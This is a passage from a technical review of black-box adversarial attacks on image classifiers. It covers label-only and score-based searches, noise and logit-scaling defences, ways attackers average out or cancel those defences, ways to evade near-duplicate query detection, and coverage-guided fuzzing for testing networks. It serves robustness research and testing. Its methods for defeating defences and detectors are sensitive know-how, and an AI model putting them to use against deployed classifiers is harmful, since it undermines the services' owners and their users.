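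None of the optimisers fooled the ImageNet network on any picture with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and the best fooled it on 90% with a budget of 0.1. Square Attack had fooled ResNet-50 on every picture with a budget of 0.05, using an average of 73 queries. Zarzecki and Arabas did not run Square Attack, and the networks differ, but the choice of network is unlikely to explain such a large gap. They used the optimisers' default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

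Their results also suggest that the optimisers sometimes did little more than sample at random. When the objective had no penalty for large perturbations, almost every success came in the first generation, which consists of 500 random draws. (The paper labels these figures queries, but they only make sense as generations.) It is unclear why later generations found almost nothing. Adding a small penalty raised the success rate of ordinary differential evolution on CIFAR-10 from 28.57% to 59.74% at a budget of 0.1, even though penalising size should not make errors easier to find.

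Zarzecki and Arabas argue that the problem calls for global optimisation because it has many local optima. They ran a simple local search many times from each unaltered picture, with different random choices, and the runs often ended with different perturbations. But this could happen even with a linear classifier, because their search raises randomly chosen values until the label changes and then reduces them one at a time, so the result depends on which values it chose. Square Attack's results on undefended networks suggest that local optima are seldom a serious obstacle when the search can make large changes and later reverse them.

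## Searching with labels only or with unreliable scores

The random searches in the last section keep a change when the classifier's scores show that it helped. They lose this guidance if the searcher sees only labels, or if the classifier's owner deliberately distorts the scores. The errors are still there, but finding them takes other methods and usually many more queries.

### Starting from a picture that is already wrong

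With labels only, practically every query near the seed image returns the same answer, which leaves the searcher with no slope to follow.

Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip them. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, therefore works backwards. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the seed. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, describe it as a random walk along the boundary:

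1. Start from a misclassified picture. For a targeted attack, any picture of the target class will do.
2. Draw random noise, remove the part that points towards or away from the seed, and scale the rest to a chosen length. Adding it moves the picture sideways, at about the same distance from the seed.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the seed.
4. Keep each move only if the label stays wrong, and repeat.

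A two-dimensional example shows why the sideways step matters. The seed is at (0, 0), and the classifier is wrong wherever the first coordinate is at least 1, so the nearest error is at (1, 0). The walk has reached (1, 3), which is 3.16 from the seed. A step straight towards the seed would restore the correct label. A sideways step to about (1.4, 2.84) keeps the distance the same, but the walk can then move towards the seed as far as (1, 2.03), which is 2.26 from it. A sideways step in the opposite direction would restore the correct label, so the attack would discard it.

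In an image with thousands of pixel values, only a small part of a random sideways step moves the image away from the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack eventually finds perturbations about as small as those from strong white-box attacks, but it typically needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

### Choosing better sideways steps

Brunner and colleagues kept the walk but drew its sideways steps from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloudy pattern from computer graphics, instead of independent noise on each pixel. Like the low-frequency version of SimBA, this changes neighbouring pixels together.

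They also applied a mask, which multiplies each value in the step by the current difference between the picture and the seed. The walk then changes little where the two pictures agree, since it would have to undo any change there later.

If the attacker has a surrogate network, its gradient can also steer the walk. The attack mixes a random sideways direction $\eta$ with the sideways part of the surrogate's gradient, $\eta_{PG}$:

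$$\eta_{\text{biased}} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}$$

With $w = 0.5$, the resulting step is about 45° from the surrogate's direction, while an ordinary random step would be almost perpendicular to it. A poor surrogate slows this attack down but would make an attack that relies entirely on transfer fail.

The test used targeted attacks on Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeded if it brought the picture within an ℓ2 distance of 25.89 of the seed.

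| How the attack draws sideways steps | Success after 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise (the original attack) | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| With surrogate gradient | 6% | 19% | 38% |
| With mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| With Perlin noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| With Perlin noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| With all three | 10% | 48% | 85% |

After 15,000 queries, Perlin noise alone added 24 percentage points and the mask alone 11, but together they added 47. The surrogate contributed little, probably because it was a poor match for the target. Plain transfer attacks succeeded on only 9% of the pictures.

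The distance limit of 25.89 is generous. It allows every number in the picture to change by 0.05, and it is about five times the ℓ2 budget in the Square Attack comparison. In one example, the attacks had to make the classifier label a picture of a bell as an ocarina. After 15,000 queries, the original attack had reached a distance of 18.52 and the biased one 4.78. Both count as successes under the 25.89 limit, but only the biased attack would have met a budget of 5.

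### Measuring the distance along a ray

Another approach turns labels back into a number. For a direction $\mathbf{d}$ from the seed $x$, let $g(\mathbf{d})$ be the shortest distance at which the label becomes wrong:

$$g(\mathbf{d}) = \min\{\,r > 0 : x + r\,\mathbf{d} \text{ has a wrong label}\,\}$$

The searcher can estimate the distance to an error in a given direction by repeated halving. If the label is right at 0 and wrong at 0.2, a query at 0.1 shows which half contains the change, and eight queries narrow it down to less than 0.001. A search can then compare directions and keep the one with the shorter distance. Halving can miss a closer error if the label changes more than once along the same direction.

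The attack RayS uses only directions in which every value is +1 or −1, so the distance to the decision boundary along a direction is also the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. It flips the signs in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance. It first tests each new direction at the current best distance, and if the label is still correct there, it discards the direction after that one query.

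RayS works well for untargeted attacks, but a ray chosen without information about the target class seldom reaches that class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a picture of the target class and records only whether each of its values is higher or lower than the corresponding value in the seed. These signs set the ray's direction, but the ray may miss the target class because the method discards the sizes of the differences. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these rays reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of rays built from pictures of other classes.

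GuidedRay rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target picture to improve its chances of finding a ray that reaches the target. It tests each resulting ray with a single query, and when one succeeds, it shortens the distance with RayS's block flips. Variety helps because similar rays tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, 73% of sets of 200 similar rays contained at least one that reached the target, compared with 98% of more varied sets. Individual rays succeeded about equally often in both cases.

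| Pictures and budget (ℓ∞) | GuidedRay, success after 1,000 queries | GuidedRay, after 5,000 | RayS, after 5,000 | Best other attack, after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 31.3% | 81.0% | 38.9% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 5.3% | 30.4% | 3.0% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.2 | 24.6% | 40.2% | 0.0% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet budget allows changes of 51 brightness steps, which people would easily see. Square Attack, which uses scores, succeeded in targeted attacks on every ImageNet picture at a quarter of that budget, with a similar number of queries. The networks differ, but targeted attacks clearly become much harder without scores. Using 30 target pictures instead of one greatly increased GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet, to 77.4%.

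On CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of pictures after 5,000 queries, and the other attacks succeeded on at most 1.3%. Adversarial training probably removes some errors, because it changes the network itself and white-box attacks also find fewer errors in networks trained this way. But label-only searches miss many errors even in undefended networks, so their low success rates here don't show how many errors remain.

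### Noise that makes the search keep bad steps

An owner who has to return scores can make them unreliable by adding noise. Suppose a proposed change raises the true margin from 0.50 to 0.51, so a random search should reject it. If the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every reported margin, the difference between two reported margins has a standard deviation of 0.071, about seven times the true change. The search then accepts the bad change 44% of the time. It accepts a change that lowers the true margin by 0.01 only 56% of the time, so its decisions are hardly more reliable than a coin toss. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, the search would accept the bad change only about once in 5,000 tries.

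Noise can also stall a search, because the search usually stores the lowest reported margin. If noise turns a true margin of 0.50 into a reported 0.38, a new picture with a true margin of 0.49 has only a 1.4% chance of being reported below 0.38.

The searcher can submit each picture many times and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers makes the noise ten times smaller, so the search would accept the bad step in this example about 8% of the time. But each comparison then requires 100 times as many queries.

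Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add the noise to the picture before the network classifies it. If $h$ is the true change in the margin and $\nu$ is the standard deviation of the noise, they prove that

$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \le \frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt{d}}{|h|},$$

where $L_0$ limits how fast the margin can change with the picture. They use this result to argue for noise that is large compared with the attacker's steps. But the formula is an upper limit on how often noise misleads the search. It doesn't guarantee that large noise will mislead it often.

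In their experiments on an ImageNet ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 lowered ordinary accuracy from 74.9% to 73.0%. They tuned each attack's step size and number of repeated queries. The noise's effect depended heavily on the attack, raising SimBA's failure rate from 28.1% to 61.2% but Square Attack's only from zero to 10.1%. Square Attack makes larger changes, so their effects are probably easier to detect through the noise.

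The effect of averaging on Qin and colleagues' defence depends on the attack, so their conclusion that the effect is limited is too general. In a separate ImageNet test with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. For NES, the failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the repeated queries left fewer steps for the attack.

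On CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 49.9% of pictures against an adversarially trained network and on 73.0% when the owner also added noise to each query. The network's weights were the same in both tests, so the 23-point increase came mainly from the noise making the remaining errors harder to find.

### What counts as an error in a noisy network

A noisy network may label the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a picture as an adversarial example if the network's average output gives the wrong label. The paper's defence adds noise to hidden features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The paper assumes that small noise leaves the average output equal to the original network's. If so, the two networks have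 the same adversarial examples, and the defence only makes them harder to find.

Under Square Attack with 10,000 queries, an undefended VGG19 network for CIFAR-10 had 0.1% accuracy. Adding noise to the hidden features raised this to 58.4%, and adding noise to the input image raised it to 27.1%. Each defence lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about 1.4 percentage points. When the attacker averaged ten answers within the same query limit, accuracy fell to 23.1% with feature noise and 3.2% with image noise.

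Noise can also disrupt label-only attacks because they send most of their queries near the boundary, where a small disturbance can flip the label. If the search works by repeatedly halving a range, one wrong label can make it discard the half that contains the error. Against the label-only attack SignFlip, adding noise to the input image raised a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 85.5%, but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images from 97.7% to 93.5%.

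### Random scaling

The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* changes the scores without changing the label. For each query, it multiplies all the logits by the same random number $m$, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. This changes the ratio between any two class probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$. If a picture has probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for frog, the true margin between cat and dog is 0.50, but the reported margin is 0.24 when $m$ is 0.5 and 0.83 when $m$ is 2.

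The table below compares random scaling with three kinds of noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Calibration error is the gap between the network's confidence and how often it is right. The last column gives the best result from averaging 25, 50 or 100 outputs.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Calibration error | Square Attack success | Success with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
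| None | 0 points | 0.027 | 100% | – |
| Noise in the picture (0.02) | 3.4 points | 0.045 | 79.0% | 94.9% |
| Noise in hidden features | 0.6 points | 0.027 | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| Noise in the logits | 0.4 points | 0.026 | 66.2% | 88.9% |
| Random scaling (0.5 to 1,000) | 0 points | 0.045 | 43.1% | 75.7% |

Random scaling did best in both attack columns, but it made the network's confidence less trustworthy. Its protection also weakened when the limit on each change doubled to 0.1, and Square Attack then succeeded on 85.5% of pictures without any averaging.

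On an ImageNet ResNet-50, random scaling cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%, and successful attacks took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 without the defence. The search seems either to succeed almost immediately or to fail, which would happen if it stored a misleadingly low margin early on and then stalled.

Dividing one difference between logits by another is probably a better attack on this defence than averaging, because every logit in an answer has the same multiplier, which cancels. In the cat example, $\ln(0.70/0.20)$ divided by $\ln(0.70/0.10)$ is 0.64, and the reported probabilities give the same result for every value of $m$. An attacker who sees all the scores could run an ordinary random search on the gap between the top two logits divided by the spread of all the logits. Large multipliers could still hide some information if the service returned only rounded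 probabilities.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that uses the network's own gradients to alter the reported probabilities, so that the slope an attacker infers from them differs from the true one. The distortion is the same every time, so attackers can't average it out. The defence keeps the top label unchanged and adds about 15% to the computing time.

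With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16. It also distorts the scores considerably. On ImageNet, it changed the class probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling with multipliers up to 10. The 0.58 total exceeds the defence's own limit of 0.5, possibly because the defence rescales the probabilities after applying the limit.

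For very small random steps, a theorem in the paper implies that the share of wrong decisions is at least the angle between the true and reported slopes divided by 180°. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle was about 25° to 28°, which corresponds to roughly 15% wrong decisions. A search that decides correctly 85% of the time should still make progress, so the angle alone doesn't seem to explain the large fall in success. The altered scores may also create false low points where the search gets stuck.

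The tests with adapted attacks are weak. One attack averages ten answers, which wastes nine-tenths of the queries when all ten are the same. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction whenever the search stalls. *Random Logit Scaling* introduced it to defeat AAA, a defence that makes the reported margin rise and fall in waves. Against AAA on CIFAR-10, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Against gradient confusion on ViT-B/16, averaging succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and Pendulum on 30.1%, both below the unmodified attack's 33.8%. An attack designed for gradient confusion might do much better.

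Random scaling and gradient confusion never change the top label, so every adversarial example for the original network still works, and a label-only attack receives exactly the same labels as before. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with AAA, which is also designed to preserve the label. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy under the SignFlip attack was 20.5% without AAA and 20.4% with it.

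### Detecting near-identical queries

An owner can also try to detect the search. A local search submits hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, and averaging makes the repetition more obvious. A detector can compare each new query with earlier ones and block an account that sends too many close matches. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long time, which forces the owner to store and search a long history. Detection, like distorting the scores, makes the classifier's errors harder to find but doesn't remove them.

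*You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can also avoid querying similar pictures. The attack submits each picture only once or twice and combines the answers from many different pictures to build one perturbation that causes errors on most of them. The version with two queries per picture estimates a gradient from pairs of opposite steps, as NES does, but averages the results of each pair over a batch of pictures that all carry the current perturbation, then uses new pictures for the next direction.

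The version with one query per picture tests each candidate perturbation on a different batch, ranks the candidates by the loss they cause, and draws new ones similar to the best. Both versions need scores as well as labels. The untargeted attacks repeat a small tile across the picture to keep the search manageable. For ImageNet, the tile contains 27 numbers in the one-query version and 192 in the two-query version.

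With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and one query for each of 40,000 ImageNet pictures, the resulting perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on 67% of new pictures. With two queries per picture, they fooled it on 71%. The rates for Inception v3 were lower, at 22% and 46%. Building a perturbation takes far more queries than attacking one picture with Square Attack, but the attacker can then apply it to any number of new pictures without further queries. It won't work on all of them, so someone who needs an error near a particular picture may still have to search around that picture.

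Targeted attacks were much more expensive. With two queries per picture, perturbations for three target classes fooled ResNet-50 on 44% to 52% of pictures after four million queries. (The abstract gives 66% for ImageNet, but the detailed results give a figure close to that only for MNIST.)

Willmott and colleagues measured how many errors the perturbations caused but did not test whether a detector would miss the queries. Their method should evade a detector that looks only for similar pictures. But the untargeted attacks add a repeating tile to every picture, so an owner who looked for such patterns might notice the attacks.

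## What a coverage guide does and why black-box search has none

The searches described so far usually stop when they find an error or run out of queries. Neither outcome shows how much of the classifier's behaviour the search has tried. Testers of ordinary software get a partial answer from a coverage measure, a number for how much of a program's possible behaviour their tests have exercised. A coverage guide is a coverage measure that a testing tool uses during testing to decide which inputs to keep and change further.

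### Fuzzing an ordinary program

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. The program below reads four bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and crashes on exactly one combination:

```
def read_header(b):
    if b[0] == 222:
        if b[1] == 173:
            if b[2] == 190:
                if b[3] == 239:
                    crash()
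```

A tester who draws all four bytes at random has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion per try. Coverage-guided fuzzing, the method behind the widely used tools AFL and libFuzzer, is much faster. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, describe the usual loop:

1. Choose an input from a stored pool, which starts with a few seeds.
2. Mutate it at random, for example by flipping bits, replacing a block or splicing two inputs together.
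3. Run the program on the new input and record which parts of the code it uses.
4. Report the input if the program crashes. Add it to the pool if it reached code that no earlier input had reached.

Suppose the pool starts with four zeros, and each mutation sets one random byte to a random value. About one try in 1,024 sets the first byte to 222. The program then reaches the second `if` for the first time, so the fuzzer stores that input even though it didn't cause a crash. Each mutation of the stored input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the second byte right. If the fuzzer picks from its pool at random, it reaches the crash after about 10,000 tries on average.

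The guide works here because the program checks one byte at a time, so each correct guess makes the program run new code. If a single line compared all four bytes at once, an input with three correct bytes would take the same path as an input with none, and the fuzzer would have to guess all four correctly together.

### Why code coverage fails on a classifier

A neural network has almost no branches of this kind. Its code multiplies the picture by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each result, and repeats this for every layer. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that the branches in this code mostly depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every picture. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks it tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons,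 the units that each compute one number.

A fuzzer that tracks code coverage would therefore record new coverage on its first picture and almost never again. With almost nothing to add to its pool, it would keep making independent random changes to its original seeds. This is random sampling, which seldom finds errors when the perturbations must be small.

### Score feedback and coverage feedback

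A searcher who can read class scores can use the margin as feedback. The margin measures how close a picture is to being misclassified, whereas coverage measures whether the picture makes the system do something new. Suppose a search around a picture of a cat has two candidates. The first lowers the margin from 0.50 to 0.40 by pushing the picture towards "dog", as earlier candidates did. The second leaves the margin at 0.50 but activates units that no earlier candidate activated. A random search keeps only the first, while a fuzzer guided by unit activations keeps only the second.

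The example program either crashes or doesn't, with no score in between, so running new code is the only sign of progress. A classifier's scores directly show progress towards an error, which is why random search can work so well without a coverage guide. Label-only search has less feedback than search that uses scores, although it can measure the distance to an error along a chosen direction.

Scores and distances don't show which behaviours remain untested. A thousand queries around the cat may all explore the boundary with "dog" and never approach the boundary with "frog". Scores and distances also don't show when to stop. A software tester can aim to run 90% of a program's branches, although reaching that target doesn't prove the program correct. A black-box searcher usually stops at an arbitrary query limit, unless a statistical rule gives a better stopping point.

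It is also hard to tell whether two errors have the same cause. If a program crashes in two unrelated functions, it probably has two bugs. A black-box search that finds two adversarial examples provides only two pictures and their wrong labels, and both errors may come from the same part of the decision boundary. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to address this by grouping pictures that had similar features and were misclassified in similar ways. They counted each group as one fault, assuming that similar errors have similar causes.

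A coverage measure wouldn't fully solve this problem either. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that software testers assume inputs that run the same code will either all fail or all pass. Adversarial examples undermine the equivalent assumption for networks, since two nearly identical pictures can receive different labels.

### DeepSearch, a fuzzer steered by scores

Not every fuzzer uses a coverage guide. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) fuzzes image classifiers using only their class scores as feedback. For each number in the picture, it tries the lowest and highest values that the ℓ∞ budget allows and notes which one gives the lower margin. It then sets every number to its lower-margin value at once. On a linear classifier with two classes, this produces the strongest possible perturbation in one pass. On a neural network, the best values may change as the picture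 changes, so DeepSearch repeats the process from the new picture.

Testing every number separately would take thousands of queries, so DeepSearch changes square groups of neighbouring pixels together. The groups start at 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 × 32 on ImageNet. If DeepSearch finds no error in a pass, it splits each group into four and tries again. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, starting with groups instead of single pixels reduced the average number of queries from 462 to 247.

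Once DeepSearch finds an error, it tries to make the perturbation smaller. It shrinks the largest permitted change by repeated halving while the label stays wrong, then searches for another error within the smaller limit. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the final perturbations were about half the size of those from the Parsimonious attack, the only other attack in the comparison that fooled the network on every picture. The query counts do not include this step.

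With a perturbation limit of 8/255, DeepSearch fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on all 1,000 test images and an ImageNet Inception v3 network on 99.3%. Under the same limits, SimBA fooled them on 71.6% and 61%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepSearch succeeded on 47.7% of images within 20,000 queries. For the other 52.3%, a tester can't tell whether the queries exercised many different behaviours of the network or only a few, because DeepSearch doesn't measure this.

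### Neuron coverage, with a small example

To measure coverage, researchers needed a substitute for lines of code, and most of them chose the activity of the network's units. A small network from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, is enough to show how the measures work. It takes two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and has two hidden layers of three units each:

$$a_1 = 4x_1 + x_2, \qquad a_2 = -2x_2, \qquad a_3 = -x_1 + x_2$$

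$$b_1 = 2a_1 - 7a_2 + a_3, \qquad b_2 = 3a_1 + 6a_2 - 5a_3, \qquad b_3 = -a_1 + 4a_2 + 9a_3$$

Each unit uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive results unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The table gives the results before ReLU for three inputs.

| Input | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
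| Q = (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| R = (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |

Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of units that at least one test input has activated above a threshold. With a threshold of zero, P activates three of the six units, so coverage is 50%. Adding Q raises it to 83%, because Q also activates $a_2$ and $b_3$. Adding R activates $a_3$, the last unit, and raises coverage to 100%. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces the coverage of the same three inputs to 50%.

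A few inputs can bring neuron coverage close to its maximum. Odena and Goodfellow cite a test in which 25 random MNIST pictures activated nearly every unit of a classifier. After that, neuron coverage can do little to guide a search, because further pictures can barely increase it.

Neuron coverage also counts each unit separately, which undermines one of the examples Pei and colleagues use to argue for it. They imagine a network that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" units are both active, as they might be for a clown. Ordinary tests would rarely include such a picture. But a red car would activate the "red" unit and an ordinary face the "nose" unit, so neuron coverage could reach 100% without testing the combination. Some later measures count combinations of units for this reason.

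### Finer measures of unit activity

*DeepGauge* (2018) divides each unit's output more finely. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each unit's lowest and highest output. For $k$-multisection coverage, the tester then divides this range into $k$ equal sections and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach. Suppose that $b_2$ ranged from 0 to 12 during training and $k$ is 4. P's output of 1.2 and R's output of 0 after the ReLU step both fall in the lowest section, and Q's output of 12 falls in the highest, so the three inputs cover two of the four sections for this unit.

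One picture can reach only one section per unit. As *DeepGini* (2019) observes, almost every picture therefore gets the same k-multisection score on its own, here 25%. The measure can't rank individual pictures, but it can still show whether a picture reaches a section that earlier ones missed.

Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. The input (0, −1.5) gives $b_2$ an output of 18, above the training maximum of 12, so it covers the upper region for that unit. A related measure, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only these upper regions. If a unit's lowest training output is zero, no input can produce a lower output after the ReLU step, so full boundary coverage is impossible.

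### Measures based on cause and effect

Sun and colleagues took their approach from MC/DC, a strict standard for testing safety-critical software such as aircraft controls. It requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "$a > 3$ or $b = 0$", testers need a pair of tests that differ only in whether $a > 3$ is true and that give different outcomes, and a pair that does the same for $b = 0$.

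Sun and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. In sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover the pair $(a_i, b_j)$ if:

- $a_i$ changes sign between the two inputs,
- every other unit in the same layer as $a_i$ keeps its sign, and
- $b_j$ changes sign.

P and Q cover the pair $(a_1, b_1)$. Between them, $a_1$ goes from 0.4 to −1 and $b_1$ from 0.8 to −14. The signs of $a_2$ and $a_3$ stay the same, because the definition counts zero as positive.

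Sun and colleagues describe such a pair as evidence that the change in $a_1$ independently affects $b_1$, but their example doesn't support this. In it, $b_1$ falls because $a_2$ rises from 0 to 2, which contributes −14. If $a_1$ had stayed at 0.4, $b_1$ would still have fallen to −13.2. The rule keeps the other units' signs fixed but lets their values change by any amount, so it doesn't isolate a cause as MC/DC does for true-or-false conditions.

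Their three other measures replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value, and the tester decides what counts as large. All four are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage. For example, full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, but the reverse isn't true. An even stricter measure, safety coverage, requires a test for every possible pattern of active and inactive units. Six units have up to 64 patterns and a hundred have up to about 10³⁰, so safety coverage is impractical for real networks.

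### Surprise

Surprise measures compare a test picture's activations with those of the training pictures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes versions that use the distance to the training activations or the estimated likelihood of seeing such activations. To calculate surprise coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into equal buckets and finds the share that contain at least one test picture. If the tests fall into four of ten buckets, coverage is 40%.

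A good score requires both familiar and unusual pictures. It is a weaker measure of variety within a bucket, because two pictures can be equally surprising for different reasons.

### TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a coverage measure that a handful of pictures couldn't fully satisfy and that would work on any type of network. Their tool, TensorFuzz, records the activations from a chosen part of the network as a list of numbers, called an activation vector. A picture counts as new if its vector is farther than a chosen distance $L$ from every stored vector.

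In the small network, suppose TensorFuzz has stored the outputs of the $b$ layer for P, Q and R, which are (0.8, 1.2, 0), (0, 12, 8) and (3, 0, 8) after the ReLU step. Neuron coverage is already 100%, but with $L = 1$ TensorFuzz can still distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. The input (0.1, 0.1) produces (1, 1.5, 0), which is only 0.36 from P's vector, so TensorFuzz discards it. The input (0.1, 0.5) produces (2.2, 0.7, 2.7), which is 3.08 from the nearest stored vector, also P's, so TensorFuzz stores it.

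The full loop is:

1. Choose a stored picture, with a preference for recent ones.
2. Add random noise. If the tester has set an ℓ∞ budget, keep the total change from the original seed image within it. Clip every value to the valid range.
3. Run the network on a batch of these pictures. Read the activations and whatever else the test needs, such as the labels.
4. Save every picture that meets the tester's objective, such as a wrong label.
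5. Look up the nearest stored activation vector for each picture, and add the picture to the pool if the distance is greater than $L$.

Comparing a picture with every stored vector would become slow, so TensorFuzz uses a fast approximate search for the nearest one. In step 1, the probability of choosing picture $k$ at time $t$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_j - t}},$$

where $t_k$ is the time when TensorFuzz stored the picture. Odena and Goodfellow explain that a new picture has an advantage that fades with time. In this formula, however, the current time $t$ cancels out. A picture stored one time unit after another always keeps a probability 2.7 times as high, and its own probability falls only when newer pictures join the pool.

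The distance $L$ determines how useful the guide is. If $L$ is too small, almost every noisy picture counts as new, and the pool fills up with near-duplicates. If it is too large, nothing counts as new, and TensorFuzz only samples around its original seeds. Even with a good value of $L$, TensorFuzz doesn't check whether a picture has moved closer to an error, so it may store one that the network classifies more confidently than the picture it was made from.

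DeepHunter, the tool by Xie and colleagues, follows the ordinary fuzzing loop more closely and can use any of six coverage measures. It can add noise to a picture or change its brightness, contrast or blur. It can also shift, scale, shear or rotate the picture, but it makes only one of these geometric changes per picture because several in a row could make the content unrecognisable. It stores a batch of pictures if the batch as a whole increases coverage. DeepHunter records misclassified pictures as results but does not return them to the pool, so it continues searching only from pictures that the network still classifies correctly.

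### What access each measure needs

Most coverage measures require more access than a black-box searcher has. According to the survey by Guo and colleagues, 73.4% of published measures use some internal information, such as activations, but not weights or gradients. Another 13.9% need full access to the network, and 12.7% use only inputs and outputs.

| Measure | What counts as new | What the tester must see |
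|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A unit exceeds the threshold for the first time | Activations of all units |
| k-multisection coverage | A unit's output falls in a new section of its training range | Activations, including those for the training data |
| Boundary coverage | A unit's output leaves its training range on a new side | Activations, including those for the training data |
| Sign-sign coverage | Two inputs cover a new pair of units | Activations before ReLU |
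| Surprise coverage | A picture falls in a new bucket of surprise values | Activations, including those for the training data |
| TensorFuzz | An activation vector is far from all stored ones | Activations of one layer, or only the output scores |

TensorFuzz can need much less access than the others because the tester chooses which activations to track. Odena and Goodfellow report that tracking only the logits often works well, so anyone with score-based access to the logits could use the same guide. If a service returns probabilities instead, the tester can take their logarithms, which equal the logits plus a constant shared by all classes, and subtract the average to remove that constant. Score-based attacks such as Square Attack have no coverage guide partly because their designers wanted to find one error with as few queries as possible, and a guide that stores pictures merely for being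 new could waste queries.

A guide based on output scores would also miss a lot. Two pictures can produce the same scores through different activity inside the network, and detecting that difference requires internal access. A searcher that sees only labels couldn't use even this guide, because it has no scores and the labels rarely change.

### Counting kinds of error

A coarser measure needs only labels. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) defines "fault coverage" as the number of different confusions in a set of errors, such as "cat labelled as dog" or "truck labelled as ship". A classifier with ten classes has 90 possible confusions. Fault coverage distinguishes a test that finds the same confusion a thousand times from one that finds many different ones.

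The tool MuL2 samples random perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length around many seed images. In two hours on a small MNIST network, it found 10,798 errors covering 56 of the 90 possible confusions. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it found 1,310 errors covering 132 of the 999,000 possible confusions. Some of the remaining confusions may never occur within the permitted distance, just as some lines of a program may be unreachable, so 100% coverage isn't a realistic target.

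MuL2 samples the same way regardless of what it has found, so its coverage measure isn't a coverage guide. It could become one if the tool used its record of confusions to send more queries to classes with few of them. Even then, it would give no feedback until the search found an error, which might take a very long time for a network that resists random noise.

### Diversity of the test pictures

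Other black-box measures look only at the pictures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues put each picture through VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and use its activations as a description of the content. They compare three measures of how varied the descriptions are, including geometric diversity:

$$G(S) = \det\left(V V^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $V$ describes one picture in the set $S$. For two pictures, $G$ is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by their rows. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have nothing in common, $G$ is 1. If they are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), $G$ is 0.36, and if they are identical, $G$ is zero. The set can't contain more pictures than there are features, because $G$ would then always be zero.

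Calculating this measure requires no queries to the classifier under test, so a tester can choose a varied set of pictures before labelling or submitting them. However, the measure is the same for every classifier, so it can't show a weakness that one network has and another lacks.

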